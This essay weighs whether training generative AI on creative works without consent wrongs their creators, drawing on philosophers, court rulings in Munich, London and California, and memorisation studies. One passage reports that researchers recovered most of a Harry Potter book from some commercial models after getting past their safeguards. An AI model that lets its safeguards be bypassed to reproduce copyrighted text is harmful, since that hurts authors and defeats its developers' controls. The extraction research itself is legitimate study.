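# Does training AI on human creative work without consent wrong the creators?

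## The complaint, and four cases to judge it by

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, pictures, music or software on request. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Meta train them by gathering an enormous collection of existing works, called the corpus, and adjusting the numbers inside the model until it predicts those works well. Living people made much of what goes into a corpus, and in most cases nobody asked their permission or paid them. Many of them call this theft. The U.S. Copyright Office drew on more than 10,000 public comments for *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), whose opening question is whether any of the acts involved require the copyright owner's consent or compensation. Dozens of lawsuits over the same question were then pending in the United States. Courts can decide only whether training is legal, which leaves moral philosophy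 to address whether it wrongs the creators, the people who made the works.

### Consent, credit and compensation

In July 2023 the Authors Guild (2023), the leading professional body for writers in the United States, sent an open letter to the heads of OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and other companies. More than 15,000 writers and supporters signed it. The Guild's president, Maya Shanbhag Lang, said of consent, credit and compensation that "all three are a must". The Guild wanted developers to get permission for copyrighted material and to pay for past and continuing use. Its complaint went beyond what copyright forbids, because it also wanted payment for the use of writers' work in a model's output even where that output breaks no law.

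Monica Boța-Moisin coined the slogan of consent, credit and compensation in 2017 to defend the cultural property of Indigenous peoples, according to *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025). Applied to AI, consent means free and informed agreement to the use of a work in training, credit means open acknowledgement of the creator's contribution, and compensation means payment in money or some other form. Kyi and colleagues interviewed 20 designers, writers and programmers. All of them wanted compensation and almost all wanted to be asked, but they disagreed about credit. Some thought themselves too obscure for it to matter, some thought it belonged to their employer, and some did not want their names near output they could not control. Several also cared much less about work they had done for a company than about their own projects. A product designer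 in France said, "If it's just about work, I don't really care", but would have been angry about the use of personal pieces. The sample is small and mostly young, and it came partly through the researchers' acquaintances, so it shows the range of creators' views better than how common each view is.

Consent and compensation are different claims, though they are easy to confuse. A homeowner has a consent claim over her garden, so she can refuse to let strangers hold a party there, whatever they offer. A farmer whose field the state takes for a road has only a compensation claim, and can usually demand a fair price but cannot refuse. The Authors Guild has proposed a collective licence under which an organisation would negotiate fees with AI companies on behalf of authors. The licence would cover past uses, but future uses only if the author had opted in. This amounts to a compensation claim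 about the past and a consent claim about the future.

British creators put consent first. The law firm Wiggin describes a framework in which a creator decides whether a developer may use her work and must be paid if she agrees. In a survey cited by the report behind the framework, 99% of about 10,000 creators say companies scraped their work without consent. This figure reflects what creators believe, since few can inspect a training corpus. In October 2026 writers' organisations in five countries launched a charter on AI. Its pledges include pushing for consent-based systems, according to *Authors, Industry Groups Announce Global ‘Charter’ for the ‘Ethical’ Use* (Albanese, 2026).

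### Lost income, free-riding and lost control

What creators want is separate from why they think they are entitled to it. The philosopher Eric Shoemaker distinguishes three complaints an artist might have about AI. The first is economic displacement, in which customers who would have paid the artist now get something similar from a machine, faster and for almost nothing. The second is free-riding, in which the developer profits from skill and effort it contributed nothing to. The third is loss of control over a style, as when strangers generate pictures in the artist's manner to advertise a cause she detests.

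Each of these can occur without the others. The Copyright Office mentions CommonCanvas, an image model that Cornell researchers trained on about 70 million pictures under Creative Commons licences, which let the public reuse a work. They reported that it performed comparably to Stable Diffusion 2, which was trained on far more pictures. An illustrator could lose commissions to CommonCanvas even though it was trained on none of her pictures, so her lost income cannot by itself show that training on her work wronged her. A developer could also free-ride on her pictures, profiting from them without reducing her sales. And a generous payment would resolve her complaint about free-riding but leave her just as angry about the posters.

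Shoemaker thinks lost income is a serious social problem but no more a theft than the ruin of hand weavers by the power loom. In *AI Art is Theft* (2024), Trystan Goetze argues instead that image generators involve an unethical kind of labour theft.

Part of the quarrel comes from treating harm, wrong and illegality as the same thing. To harm someone is to leave her worse off, while to wrong her is to break a duty owed to her in particular. A novelist loses sales when a rival writes a better thriller, but the rival has not wronged her. A burglar who photographs her diary, tells nobody and forgets about it has wronged her, even though she is no worse off. Law is separate again, because legislators can permit acts that wrong people and forbid acts that don't. New technology widens the gap between what is wrong and what is illegal. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed that if people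 were invulnerable to violence, they might not need laws against murder and battery. Shoemaker suggests, on the artists' behalf, that AI has done the reverse by making them vulnerable in a way that lawmakers had no reason to foresee.

### From the book to the output

"Training on a novel" is shorthand for a chain of acts, which different people may carry out years apart. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a law article, treats this chain as a supply chain and follows works along it. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) counts eight stages, starting with the writing of the work. Five acts matter most for the moral question.

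A developer first has to obtain a copy of the work by buying it, downloading it from a pirate library, or scraping it, which means running a program that collects pages from the public web. The Authors Guild alleged in 2023 that most of the books in training sets came from pirate sources. Buying has since become a method too. Entangled Text's *Irish Writers Union tells lawmakers AI firms bought 2 million used books* (2026) reports that the union told an Irish parliamentary committee that technology firms had bought about two million used books to scan and destroy. The developer then stores an ordinary, word-for-word copy of the text in its corpus, where it can be used to train one model after another.

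Training comes next. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, which start out random. It takes in text as tokens, numbers that stand for words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. The Copyright Office uses a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Given "There are few", the model assigns some probability *p* to "people". The usual measure of its error at that point is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. A training program adds up the errors over a batch of text, calculates how the total *L* would change with each weight *w*, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

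*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. If the model gave "people" a probability of 0.01, its error was about 4.6. An adjustment that raises the probability to 0.02 reduces the error to about 3.9. The program repeats this over the whole corpus. No step saves a copy of the sentence in the model, although some models can afterwards reproduce stretches of their training works almost word for word, which is called memorisation.

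One author's share of the training data is tiny. The Copyright Office cites a 2022 Google language model trained on more than two billion documents, including four million books that made up about a fifth of the data by size. Ten novels of average length would be roughly one part in two million of such a corpus.

Fine-tuning runs the same loop again on a finished model, using a small, deliberately chosen set of works. Ten novels would be a tiny fraction of a general corpus, but they can be the entire fine-tuning set. Last, the model produces output in response to a user's request. Because the user chooses the request, they may bear some responsibility for the output.

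One of these acts can be wrong when the others are not. A developer that steals a book has wronged somebody before training starts, but the theft does not show that the training was a second wrong, or that it would have been innocent if the developer had bought the book. One act can still affect how another is judged. In American law, as *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* points out, whether a model's output counts as fair use can depend on how the developer assembled the data.

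### What copyright protects, and why

Copyright gives its holder, who may be the author, a publisher or an employer, control over copying a work and distributing it publicly. It covers expression, not ideas, a basic principle that the International Center for Law & Economics restates in its comments on AI. Anyone may write about a village schoolmistress who forges letters from her dead brother, but they may not reprint another author's chapters about her without permission. Copyright doesn't cover style either. Courts ask whether a new work is "substantially similar" to an existing one, and *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) argues that this test fits AI badly, since a model can imitate a style closely without copying content. The most important exception to copyright for AI is fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission.

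Philosophers have justified rights of this kind in three main ways. The labour argument, which comes from John Locke in the seventeenth century, is that people own what they make because they have mixed their labour with it. The Prindle Institute (2023) applies this argument to the datasets used to train AI. The personality argument, which Immanuel Kant gave an early version of in 1785, is that a published work is its author's own speech, and others may not take control of it from her. The argument from consequences is that rights in works are justified only by the good they do, chiefly by encouraging people to produce new works.

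### The novelist and the young writer

Suppose a novelist has published ten novels, holds the rights to them, and has posted some short stories free on her website. Nobody asks her about AI. Suppose also that no model reproduces her sentences, so the only issue is what people have done with her work.

| | How they get the text | What she earns from that copy | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
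| Case A | A developer buys the ten novels and scans them | One royalty per book at most, and none on a second-hand copy | Trains a general model on them, among millions of other books |
| Case B | A developer downloads the same novels from a pirate library | Nothing | Trains the same general model |
| Case C | A developer scrapes her free stories | Nothing, as with any reader | Trains the same general model |
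| Case D | A developer buys the ten novels | As in Case A | Fine-tunes a finished model on them alone, to write like her |
| The young writer | He buys or borrows the novels and reads the stories online | The usual royalty, if any | Learns to write |

Cases A and B differ only in how the developer got the books, so if B is worse, it is because of the piracy, and the additional wrong lies in obtaining or keeping the copies. In Case C she can hardly complain that the developer avoided paying, because the stories were free. She can say that she posted them for people to read, and that training a commercial model is a different use. Many creators are in a weaker position than hers because they publish on platforms that other companies own. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, notes that Meta trains its AI on public Facebook and Instagram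 posts going back to 2007 and that users in many countries have no practical way to opt out.

In Case D, the developer has singled her out, the model would be useless for its purpose without her novels, and the output competes for her own readers. Liang and Lu propose a test that seems to fit, under which an output infringes on a work if the model could not have generated it without that work in its corpus. Outputs in Case A probably would not infringe, since removing ten books from millions changes little about what a model can write. Case D is harder to judge than it looks because the test considers one work at a time, and a model trained on nine of her novels might imitate her nearly as well as one trained on ten.

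The young writer reads everything the novelist has published, several times. He takes over her pacing and her way of ending a chapter, and his first novel wins some of her readers. All three of Shoemaker's complaints apply to him to some degree. He takes some of her sales, he profits from her effort, and there is now fiction in her style that she did not write and may dislike. Yet hardly anyone would say that he has wronged her. Bozenhard says the central challenge is to formulate a right that lets creators restrict AI training without restricting human learning. Anyone who thinks the developer wrongs the novelist in Case A must find something the developer does that the young writer does not, or accept that the young writer wrongs her too.

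## What a trained model keeps of a work

Unlike the young writer, the developer may end up with a copy of the novelist's books inside its product. The young writer has her novels on his shelf, but people who buy his first novel don't get hers with it. If a model keeps only general lessons about pacing and dialogue, her complaint about training has to rest on something other than copying. But if the model can reproduce her chapters for strangers, she has the complaint that authors have always had against pirates.

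The training corpus consists of copies of works, and the processors hold temporary copies during training. The dispute is about whether the weights, which the developer rents out or publishes after training, also contain copies.

### How numbers can hold a text

Although training saves no sentences as such, a model's next-token probabilities can still pin down a text. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a passage, each given the tokens before it, gives the probability that the model will produce the whole passage word for word. For 50 tokens, or a little under 40 words:

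*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Suppose a model gives each correct token a probability of one half, which would be very good for ordinary prose. Then *P*, its chance of producing a 50-token passage exactly, is about one in a quadrillion. For *P* to reach one half, the tokens need an average probability of about 0.986. Some text is that predictable for anyone, such as a list of the months or contract boilerplate, but a page of a novel isn't. Someone who knew English perfectly and knew the plot would still have no real chance of guessing the next 40 words exactly. So if a model has an even chance of reproducing a novelist's paragraph exactly, training must have stored that paragraph in the weights in some form. Similarly, a compressed music file contains no sound and looks nothing like a score, but the right program can play the song from it.

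Whether a model memorises a given work depends heavily on repetition. *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), a High Court judgment in London about the image model Stable Diffusion, gives an explanation that both sides agreed on. A single picture changes the weights only slightly, because the other pictures in its batch may push them in other directions, and the training program doesn't use it again until it has gone through all the others. A picture that occurs a thousand times in the corpus pushes the weights in the same direction a thousand times. In this explanation, duplication is presumed to be the main cause of memorisation, in combination with patterns too unusual for the model to represent together with others. Training too many times on the same works has the same effect as duplicates in the corpus.

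The judgment also cites an expert, Professor Brox, who pointed out that the training pictures came to about 220 terabytes and the weights to 3.44 gigabytes, about 64,000 times less. That difference rules out a model that stores everything, but not one that stores a few works, especially texts, which take up far less room. A file of 3.44 gigabytes could hold nearly 7,000 novels as plain text, at half a megabyte each, though the weights also have to hold whatever else the model learned.

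### Getting the text back out

Researchers measure memorisation by trying to recover training works from the model. In 2023 a team led by Nicholas Carlini tried this on an early version of Stable Diffusion. They chose the 350,000 pictures that occurred most often in its training data, because the model was most likely to have memorised those. They generated 500 images from each picture's caption and found roughly a hundred near-copies of training pictures, or about three for every ten thousand pictures chosen.

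*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 14 models whose developers publish the weights had memorised any of 200 books. Anyone with the weights can calculate *P* directly, without waiting for a passage to turn up in the output. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part, but there were large exceptions. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of producing the next 50 tokens exactly for about 42% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. For an earlier Meta model of similar size, the figure was about 4%.

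The 42% understates what someone could recover. A program that always picks the likeliest token will reproduce the text as long as the right token is the most probable one at each step, even if it is not nearly certain. Run this way, Llama 3.1 70B produced almost the entire book from its first few words. For *Sandman Slim*, an ordinary commercial fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey from 2009, the comparable figure was only 0.13%, or about 130 words in a novel of 100,000.

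Most people use models whose weights the developer keeps private. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tests four of these, all from 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. The researchers gave each model a short phrase from the beginning of a book to complete. If the continuation was close enough to the real text, they repeatedly asked the model to go on. Gemini and Grok complied directly, but the other two did so only after the researchers got past their safeguards. The researchers recovered about 96% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word from Claude, 77% from Gemini and 70% from Grok. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after about 4%. Attempts on other books often failed.

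A model may hold a book even if nobody has extracted it. The test on commercial models dropped any book whose opening the model didn't reproduce, so it would have missed a novel if the model had memorized the last chapter but not the opening. Developers also adjust trained models to stop them from reciting works. OpenAI told a Munich court that it takes many such measures, and that removing a particular work from a trained model is not currently possible. A model may therefore have stopped reciting a book that is still in its weights.

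Other features of the tests also raise the figures. The researchers chose the settings that extracted the most text from each commercial model, which is fair for finding out what a model holds but is a poor guide to what ordinary users receive. Harry Potter is also highly unrepresentative. Fans have quoted it online for more than twenty years, so a corpus may contain many of its passages hundreds of times. Most novels get a few reviews and perhaps one pirated copy. There is less evidence on those books, but it suggests that models keep very little of them.

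### Munich and London

In November 2025 two European courts had to decide, a week apart, whether weights contain copies. They gave opposite answers.

The Munich case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued two companies in the OpenAI group. Neither side disputed that the lyrics were in the training data. With web search switched off, GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, and it gave them the lyrics with some changes. OpenAI replied that a model stores only relations between tokens learned from the whole corpus, not any particular text, and that probabilities for a particular sequence arise only when a user types something. It also said that GEMA had provoked the outputs by trying repeatedly and by setting up custom versions of the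 chatbot as experts on lyrics.

In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the regional court LG München I mostly sided with GEMA. It held that comparing the original lyrics with the model's answer to a simple question is enough to prove memorisation. The lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be chance, according to PwC's summary, *LG München* (2025). GEMA did not have to point to a separate record of each song inside the model. In the court's view, a work broken up into parameters is still a copy if someone can make it perceptible again. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs. A user who provokes an output may become responsible for it instead, but a user who just asks for a song's lyrics does not.

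In London, the picture agency Getty Images had accused Stability AI of training Stable Diffusion on millions of its photographs without permission. By the end of the trial Getty had dropped most of its copyright case, because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom and Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed outputs. Getty still claimed that the model itself, which people in Britain had downloaded, was an "infringing copy". It argued that this was so because making the model in Britain would have involved infringement, and it did not argue that the weights contained its photographs.

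Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that something without physical form, such as a file in the cloud, can be an infringing copy. But she held that, to count as one, it must have contained a copy at some point. An earlier case had treated a memory chip as an infringing copy only for the fraction of a second it held the copied data. She found that the weights of Stable Diffusion "have never contained or stored an infringing copy".

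The two rulings conflict less than this suggests. The experts in London agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to its training pictures, but there was no evidence that it had memorised any of Getty's. The judge was therefore ruling on weights that both parties described as free of copies, while the Munich court had lyrics that the model had reproduced. The London test is whether the weights ever contained a copy, so Getty might well have won on it if it had shown the court its own photographs recovered from the model.

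Neither ruling is final. In the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal, saying that reasonable lawyers may differ on the meaning of "infringing copy". Getty's case was due before the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. OpenAI has also appealed, and its appeal was still pending in August 2026, when Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reported a second win for GEMA in Munich, against Suno, whose model generates music. That case concerned six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", and the court again treated memorisation in the model as copying, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*.

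The Munich court has the stronger argument that a trained model can contain song lyrics, however the appeal court interprets the German statute. GEMA's lawyers typed in little more than a title and got verses back. The verses were not in the prompt and the chatbot was not searching the web, so they must have come from the model. Critics of the rulings hold that a model stores information only in atomised form and assembles it when prompted, a view that Pinsent Masons describes without endorsing. This is a reasonable account of the mechanism, but it does not explain where the words came from, and by the same reasoning a compressed file would contain no song.

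### The journal in the sculpture gallery

Shoemaker, the philosopher who distinguished the three complaints, builds his defence of image generators on the premise that they contain no copies of the works they were trained on. He imagines someone who walks through the sculpture section of the Louvre and notes in a journal the range of heights, the materials, the motifs and the curves, and how these go together. She then sells the journal to a friend who wants to be a sculptor. The journal contains no copy of any sculpture, and Shoemaker thinks a trained model likewise contains no copies of its training pictures.

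The analogy suits most works in most models. Cooper and colleagues' main result and Carlini's low rate of recovery are both what we would expect from it. But it fails for the exceptions. Suppose one page of the journal recorded the position of every point on the surface of a single statue. The page would be a column of figures, as unlike marble as the rest of the journal, but the friend could cast a duplicate from it. The weights of Llama 3.1 70B contain something like that page for the first Harry Potter book. Shoemaker supports his premise partly by noting that no component of an image generator would resemble a training picture. The same is true of a photograph saved on a disk, so it is more useful to compare the original with what comes out.

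He accepts that a generator can produce a near-copy, but considers this neither necessary nor ordinary and assumes that the user would have to write the prompt for that purpose. This is wrong for song lyrics in a chatbot, because people ordinarily ask for the words of a song. It holds up better for pictures, which were his subject. A version of his premise that fits the evidence is that training does not have to leave a copy in the model and usually doesn't. That is enough to support his larger argument, that artists too learn from earlier work without copying it, but only for works that the model has not memorised.

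### What this changes for the novelist

The four cases assumed that no model reproduces the novelist's sentences. In Case A this is a safe assumption if her sales are typical for a novelist. Her ten books are among millions, training processes each one only a handful of times, and the model probably keeps little of them beyond some stray phrases. The assumption is unsafe if she is as famous as J. K. Rowling. Case B involves the same general model, so the piracy makes no difference to what the weights keep. A model could reproduce more of her writing in Case C than in either, because free stories are easy to repost. If her fans have copied one onto hundreds of sites, a model may retain far more of it than of any novel she sells.

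The assumption is hardest to believe in Case D. The experts in the London case warned against training too long on the same works and against using works that are too alike. A developer that fine-tunes on ten novels by one author risks both, because her books are the entire training set and the program may run through them many times. The developer can reduce the risk by stopping early and testing whether the model reproduces her passages, but until it has done so, it has no grounds for saying that the model has learned only her manner. If her chapters are in the weights, a company that publishes those weights is distributing part of her work, which the single royalty it paid for each book doesn't cover. She can object as she would to any unlicensed edition. The comparison with the young writer doesn't help the developer, because the young writer may not publish her chapters either.

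## Would the complaint also condemn human learning?

If a model has kept almost nothing of the novelist's books, the young writer becomes the developer's best defence. He learned from everything she published and asked nobody, so it is hard to see why a company that trains a model should need her permission. In full, the argument runs:

1. People learn from protected works without asking the creators, and they wrong no one by doing so.
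2. Training a model on protected works does nothing to the creators that is morally different.
3. So training a model on protected works wrongs no one.

The Prindle Institute sets out a version of this argument on behalf of AI's defenders. In *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, an essay for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault (2026) argues that anyone with lawful access to information is free to read, analyse and build on it. Perault describes this as a freedom that people have, then warns that new limits on AI would erode it, so Perault's argument depends on premise 2 as much as the numbered argument does.

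Few people would give up the first premise, because that would mean everyone who ever picked up a tune from the radio did something wrong. Bozenhard's challenge therefore amounts to a human-learning test, which a complaint against training passes only if it does not also condemn people who learn from works.

Premise 1 covers less than it seems to, though. *Unfair Learning* (Atkinson 2025) examines the legal case for fair use and eight further arguments for excusing AI developers, and contends that every one of them applies at least as well to individual people. If wanting to learn from a book excused copying all of it without permission, hardly anyone would have to pay for a copyrighted work. The young writer may learn whatever he likes from the novels, but he can't take them from the shop without paying just because he intends to learn from them. So the comparison can defend only what a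 developer does with a properly obtained text, not the download from the pirate library in Case B.

### A copyright as broad as a patent

Shoemaker defends premise 2 by asking what kind of right would stop training. The free-riding complaint depends on artists being entitled to the value other people get from their work, whatever the use. Copyright has never given them that entitlement. A patent comes much closer, since its owner can stop others from making, using or selling the invention and, if it is a process, from selling what they make with it.

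Patents are hard to get. An inventor has to apply and show that the invention is new, useful and not obvious. Only 55.8% of the applications filed in the United States between 1996 and 2005 ended in a patent, and challengers often overturn patents after that. A person gets a copyright just by writing down or otherwise recording something original. Shoemaker thinks the breadth of each right explains how hard it is to get. A legislature can give narrow rights to everyone because they leave other people plenty of room.

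A right against every use of a work would be as broad as a patent and as easy to get as a copyright. Artists use earlier art all the time, and perhaps nobody could make art without doing so. Under such a right, a novelist would need a licence from the author of each novel that shaped hers, just as the maker of an improved machine may need one from whoever holds the patent on the original. Those authors would in turn have needed licences from the authors who shaped their work. Shoemaker expects that struggling artists would pay far more in fees to the dominant sellers of culture than they collected.

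The obvious way to avoid condemning human learning is to propose a right that covers only AI training. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes one because large AI systems can process so much material. Shoemaker considers a narrower right of this sort and calls it ad hoc. If the complaint is free-riding, he sees no reason why a painter should control what a machine does with her picture but not what another painter does with it. The only motive he can find for such a right is to protect artists from disruption, and he expects that the public would lose more than the artists gained, because people want quick, cheap pictures.

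The comparison with human learning works well against a creator who says that training takes what belongs to her, since human artists who learn from her work would then be taking it too. It works less well against someone who justifies copyright by its results. In 1984 Congress barred shops from renting out records without permission but left them free to rent out novels, because customers were taping the records at home. No theory of what musicians naturally own would produce that rule, but it was still a sensible response to the tape recorder. A right against training could be justified in the same way if the evidence about its effects supported it. However, that justification would rest on the public's interest in new work, so it wouldn't show that a developer who trains without permission today wrongs the creator.

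To object to AI training without also condemning human learning, a creator has to find a difference between the two that meets two conditions. It must separate all training from all human learning, and it must explain a duty owed to the creator. A difference that fails the first condition might still support a complaint against some training, but not against training in general. Many differences fail the second. For example, models run on electricity and people don't, but nobody thinks this gives a novelist a grievance.

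### Copies that nobody reads

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), a study of how readers rate AI imitations of well-known authors, gives the most common answer, that "humans read; AI systems copy". Human memory doesn't store books word for word, but developers can't train a model without first making copies.

*Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), from a case that three authors brought against Anthropic, describes how the company copied each book it selected for training. Its engineers made a working copy from the company's digital library, a cleaned copy without headers and page numbers, and a tokenized copy, which they copied repeatedly during training. Anthropic admitted that it would be impractical even to estimate the total number of copies. *Comparing AI Training to Human Learning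 Is Cartoonishly Absurd*, a reply to the ruling from the Copyright Alliance, an organisation of rights holders, objects that developers copy and keep complete works.

Copying comes close to separating training from human learning, but people sometimes learn by copying too. The young writer might type out one of the novelist's chapters to get a feel for the rhythm of her sentences. When he reads the free stories on her website, his computer copies them to display them. But he could learn from her work without copying it, and a developer couldn't train a model on it that way.

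It is harder to say why the copying should wrong the novelist. A pirated edition takes sales from her or puts her words in front of readers against her wishes. The copies on a developer's machines do neither, because nobody reads them. Shoemaker similarly argues that copying pictures during training communicates nothing to any audience, so it can't count as making the artist speak. If the young writer photocopied a novel he owned, cut up the photocopy to study how the chapters fit together, and then burned it, he would have made a complete copy without wronging anyone.

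One reply is that the developer wants what copyright protects. Judge Vince Chhabria makes this point in a second case, which Richard Kadrey and twelve other authors brought against Meta. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), he contrasts Meta's models with Google Books, which lets people search the text of scanned books. The search would work just as well if the books were gibberish. A language model needs good writing, and what it learns from word order and word choice comes from the writers' creative decisions. This is true, and it refutes the idea that developers use books only as raw data. But the young writer also wants the novelist's books because they are well written, so the point doesn't distinguish him from the developer.

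### Speed, scale and the schoolroom

In *AI Art is Theft*, Goetze finds that AI training differs from human learning mainly in speed and scale. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and later bought millions of printed ones. A person reading one book a week would need about 135,000 years to get through the pirated copies alone. A single model can also write for millions of people at once, while the young writer may produce a novel every year or two.

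In June 2025 the judges in the two cases disagreed about how much this matters. The authors suing Anthropic had complained that its models would lead to an explosion of competing books. Judge William Alsup replied that they might as well complain about "training schoolchildren to write well", which would also produce competition, and that copyright does not exist to protect authors from competitors. He added that someone who read and memorised all the modern classics, then wrote in a blend of their styles, would of course not be breaking copyright law.

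Two days later Chhabria called the comparison to teaching schoolchildren an "inapt analogy". He said that teaching children to write is not remotely like making a product that one person could use to generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the time. Both judges ruled for the developer on the training itself, but Chhabria did so only because the plaintiffs had offered no real evidence that competing works would flood the market.

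Elsewhere in his order, Chhabria counted the same scale in Meta's favour. Several law professors had argued that training a model on a book is like a person reading it. He rejected the comparison, partly because people don't read by guessing missing words billions of times. He imagined a professor who copies a book for a student. The professor helps one person, whereas Meta built a tool that can help anyone to write, from a playwright looking for ideas to a company that needs software. Chhabria thought this made Meta's use of the books more valuable to the public and also a greater threat to their authors.

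The judges were mostly comparing different things, Alsup how writers learn and Chhabria what the learner can do afterwards. Chhabria is right that people and models differ in what they can do afterwards, since a class of thirty children might yield one novelist after twenty years. Alsup also gave no general reason why a company's machine should be allowed to do what a reader may do. The authors had argued that computers should not be allowed to do what people do, and he answered mainly by distinguishing the precedent they cited, which concerned a legal search tool whose maker had trained it on a competitor's material.

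Competition does not become a wrong just because there are more competitors. If a thousand gifted young writers took up a novelist's genre in the same year, they might ruin her without any of them breaking a duty to her. Scale also doesn't separate all AI training from all human learning. A researcher can train a small model on a hundred novels and never release it, while a publisher can hire two hundred ghostwriters.

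The scale of AI training can support a complaint by creators as a group. Someone who fishes a lake with a rod wrongs nobody, but someone who empties it with a trawler wrongs the others who fish there, including those who have never caught anything. Goetze argues similarly that artists share a pool of earlier art from which they can make a living, and that image generators use it so heavily that little of its value is left for them. But artists whose work was never in any corpus could also make this complaint, just as they could complain about lost income, so it cannot explain why a developer should have asked this novelist before using these ten books.

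### Freedom of thought

In 2026 James McIntyre proposed another kind of difference between human learning and AI training, which Bozenhard sets out in his reply. McIntyre argues that even if creators had a right as broad as a patent, and so could block most uses of their work, people would usually still be free to learn from it, because their right to freedom of thought would outweigh the creator's right. He argues that a model has no moral status and therefore no freedom of thought, so nothing would outweigh the creator's right and the developer would need permission.

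If models lack moral status, that difference separates training from human learning more clearly than copying or scale does. It applies whether a model is trained on one book or millions, and every human learner has moral status, however young.

McIntyre's argument exempts people from a broad right without showing that anyone holds it. A delivery robot has no freedom of movement, but that alone doesn't entitle a homeowner to bar it from the public pavement. She would also need some claim over the pavement. McIntyre accepts this limitation. He doubts that creators have such broad rights, because of what authorship is like, and he puts more weight on a second argument, about what website owners may forbid.

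The exemption may also be too narrow. Freedom of thought protects what the young writer takes in, but he also publishes a novel and sells it to some of her readers. If she had a right over nearly every use of her work, he would need another freedom to sell what he made with it, and that freedom would have to outweigh her right nearly every time. Otherwise he would still need Shoemaker's licences to publish.

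The people who train a model have freedom of thought, even though the model has none. A literary scholar who uses a program to count the adjectives in ten novels is exercising her own freedom to study them, which is the liberty Perault describes. Developers could say they are doing the same on a larger scale.

This reply works better for the scholar than for the company. Freedom of speech doesn't include a right to use a loudspeaker at midnight, and freedom of thought need not include a right to use every machine that processes books. The scholar also ends up understanding the novels, which Anthropic's engineers didn't need to do. According to Alsup's order, they browsed titles and sometimes opened books to decide what to include. Still, if the scholar's program counts as part of her thinking, some small models probably do too, and then the distinction is no longer between people and machines.

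### Who answers for what a model learned

Bozenhard looks to responsibility for the difference between human learning and AI training. Human creators have to answer for how they use the work of others, which he calls inspirational responsibility. This is partly moral and concerns credit and respect for other creators' contributions and interests, so we blame plagiarists. It is also partly aesthetic, so we praise James Joyce for what he made of the *Odyssey* in *Ulysses* and may fault a writer of fan fiction who adds nothing to the original. A responsible person can also give reasons for what they do. Bozenhard thinks this holds even for reading, since we might ask a man why he is reading a book of misogynistic jokes, but nobody would ask a model why it had extracted patterns from one.

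Most philosophers deny that AI systems can be responsible for anything, though Bozenhard cites a paper to the contrary. He thinks this difference between AI and humans matters because creative life depends on responsibility. He argues that if people stopped caring who is responsible for a borrowing, they would gradually lose their concern for attribution and originality, and their trust in their colleagues.

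Responsibility doesn't quite separate AI training from all human learning. A two-year-old who sings a song she has heard wrongs no songwriter, even though she can't give reasons for her use of it and nobody could sensibly blame her for a dull performance. Bozenhard could correctly answer that she is a person and will become responsible, but that answer relies on her being a person rather than on her being responsible.

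A bigger difficulty is that developers are people, or companies run by people, who can answer for what they put into a corpus. Bozenhard replies that responsibility might then be spread so widely that there is too much of it, but that seems a weak reason for treating it as missing. Hundreds of people work on a film, and the studio still has to answer for a stolen script. Alsup's order names some of the people who made the choices at Anthropic. A co-founder, Ben Mann, downloaded one pirate library in 2021 and millions of books from another a few months later. Tom Turvey, whom the company hired to obtain "all the books in the world", wrote to publishers about licences and then let the conversations lapse. The company valued books by authors like the plaintiffs for their good writing. Anyone can ask these people for their reasons, as the court did.

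Even if nobody answered for the training, the developer would not necessarily need permission. The young writer is answerable for how he uses the novels, but he doesn't have to ask before he reads them. Responsibility seems to require that someone can say where a borrowing came from and defend it. That might support a duty to disclose what is in a corpus or to credit its creators, but a power to forbid training needs a further argument. Bozenhard leaves open what property right his idea could support, and calls this a crucial question for further work.

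### Buying the book and giving something back

Readers support writers by buying books, and some grow up to write books that other writers learn from. On this view, an AI developer takes from the culture without helping to keep it going.

The point about buying is the weaker one. The young writer may have borrowed all the novels from a library or a friend, and he read the stories for free. The developer in Case A paid at least as much as he did. If payment made the difference, training on purchased books would be fine, and creators who demand consent don't believe that.

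Shoemaker rejects the charge of theft but takes the point about contribution seriously. He compares human artists to native plants, which grow in soil that earlier plants made and enrich it in turn. Each artist can take on only so much work and usually makes a narrow range of things, which leaves room for others. He compares AI images to an invasive species. Growing in the same soil is not wrong, but they may crowd out everything else that lives there.

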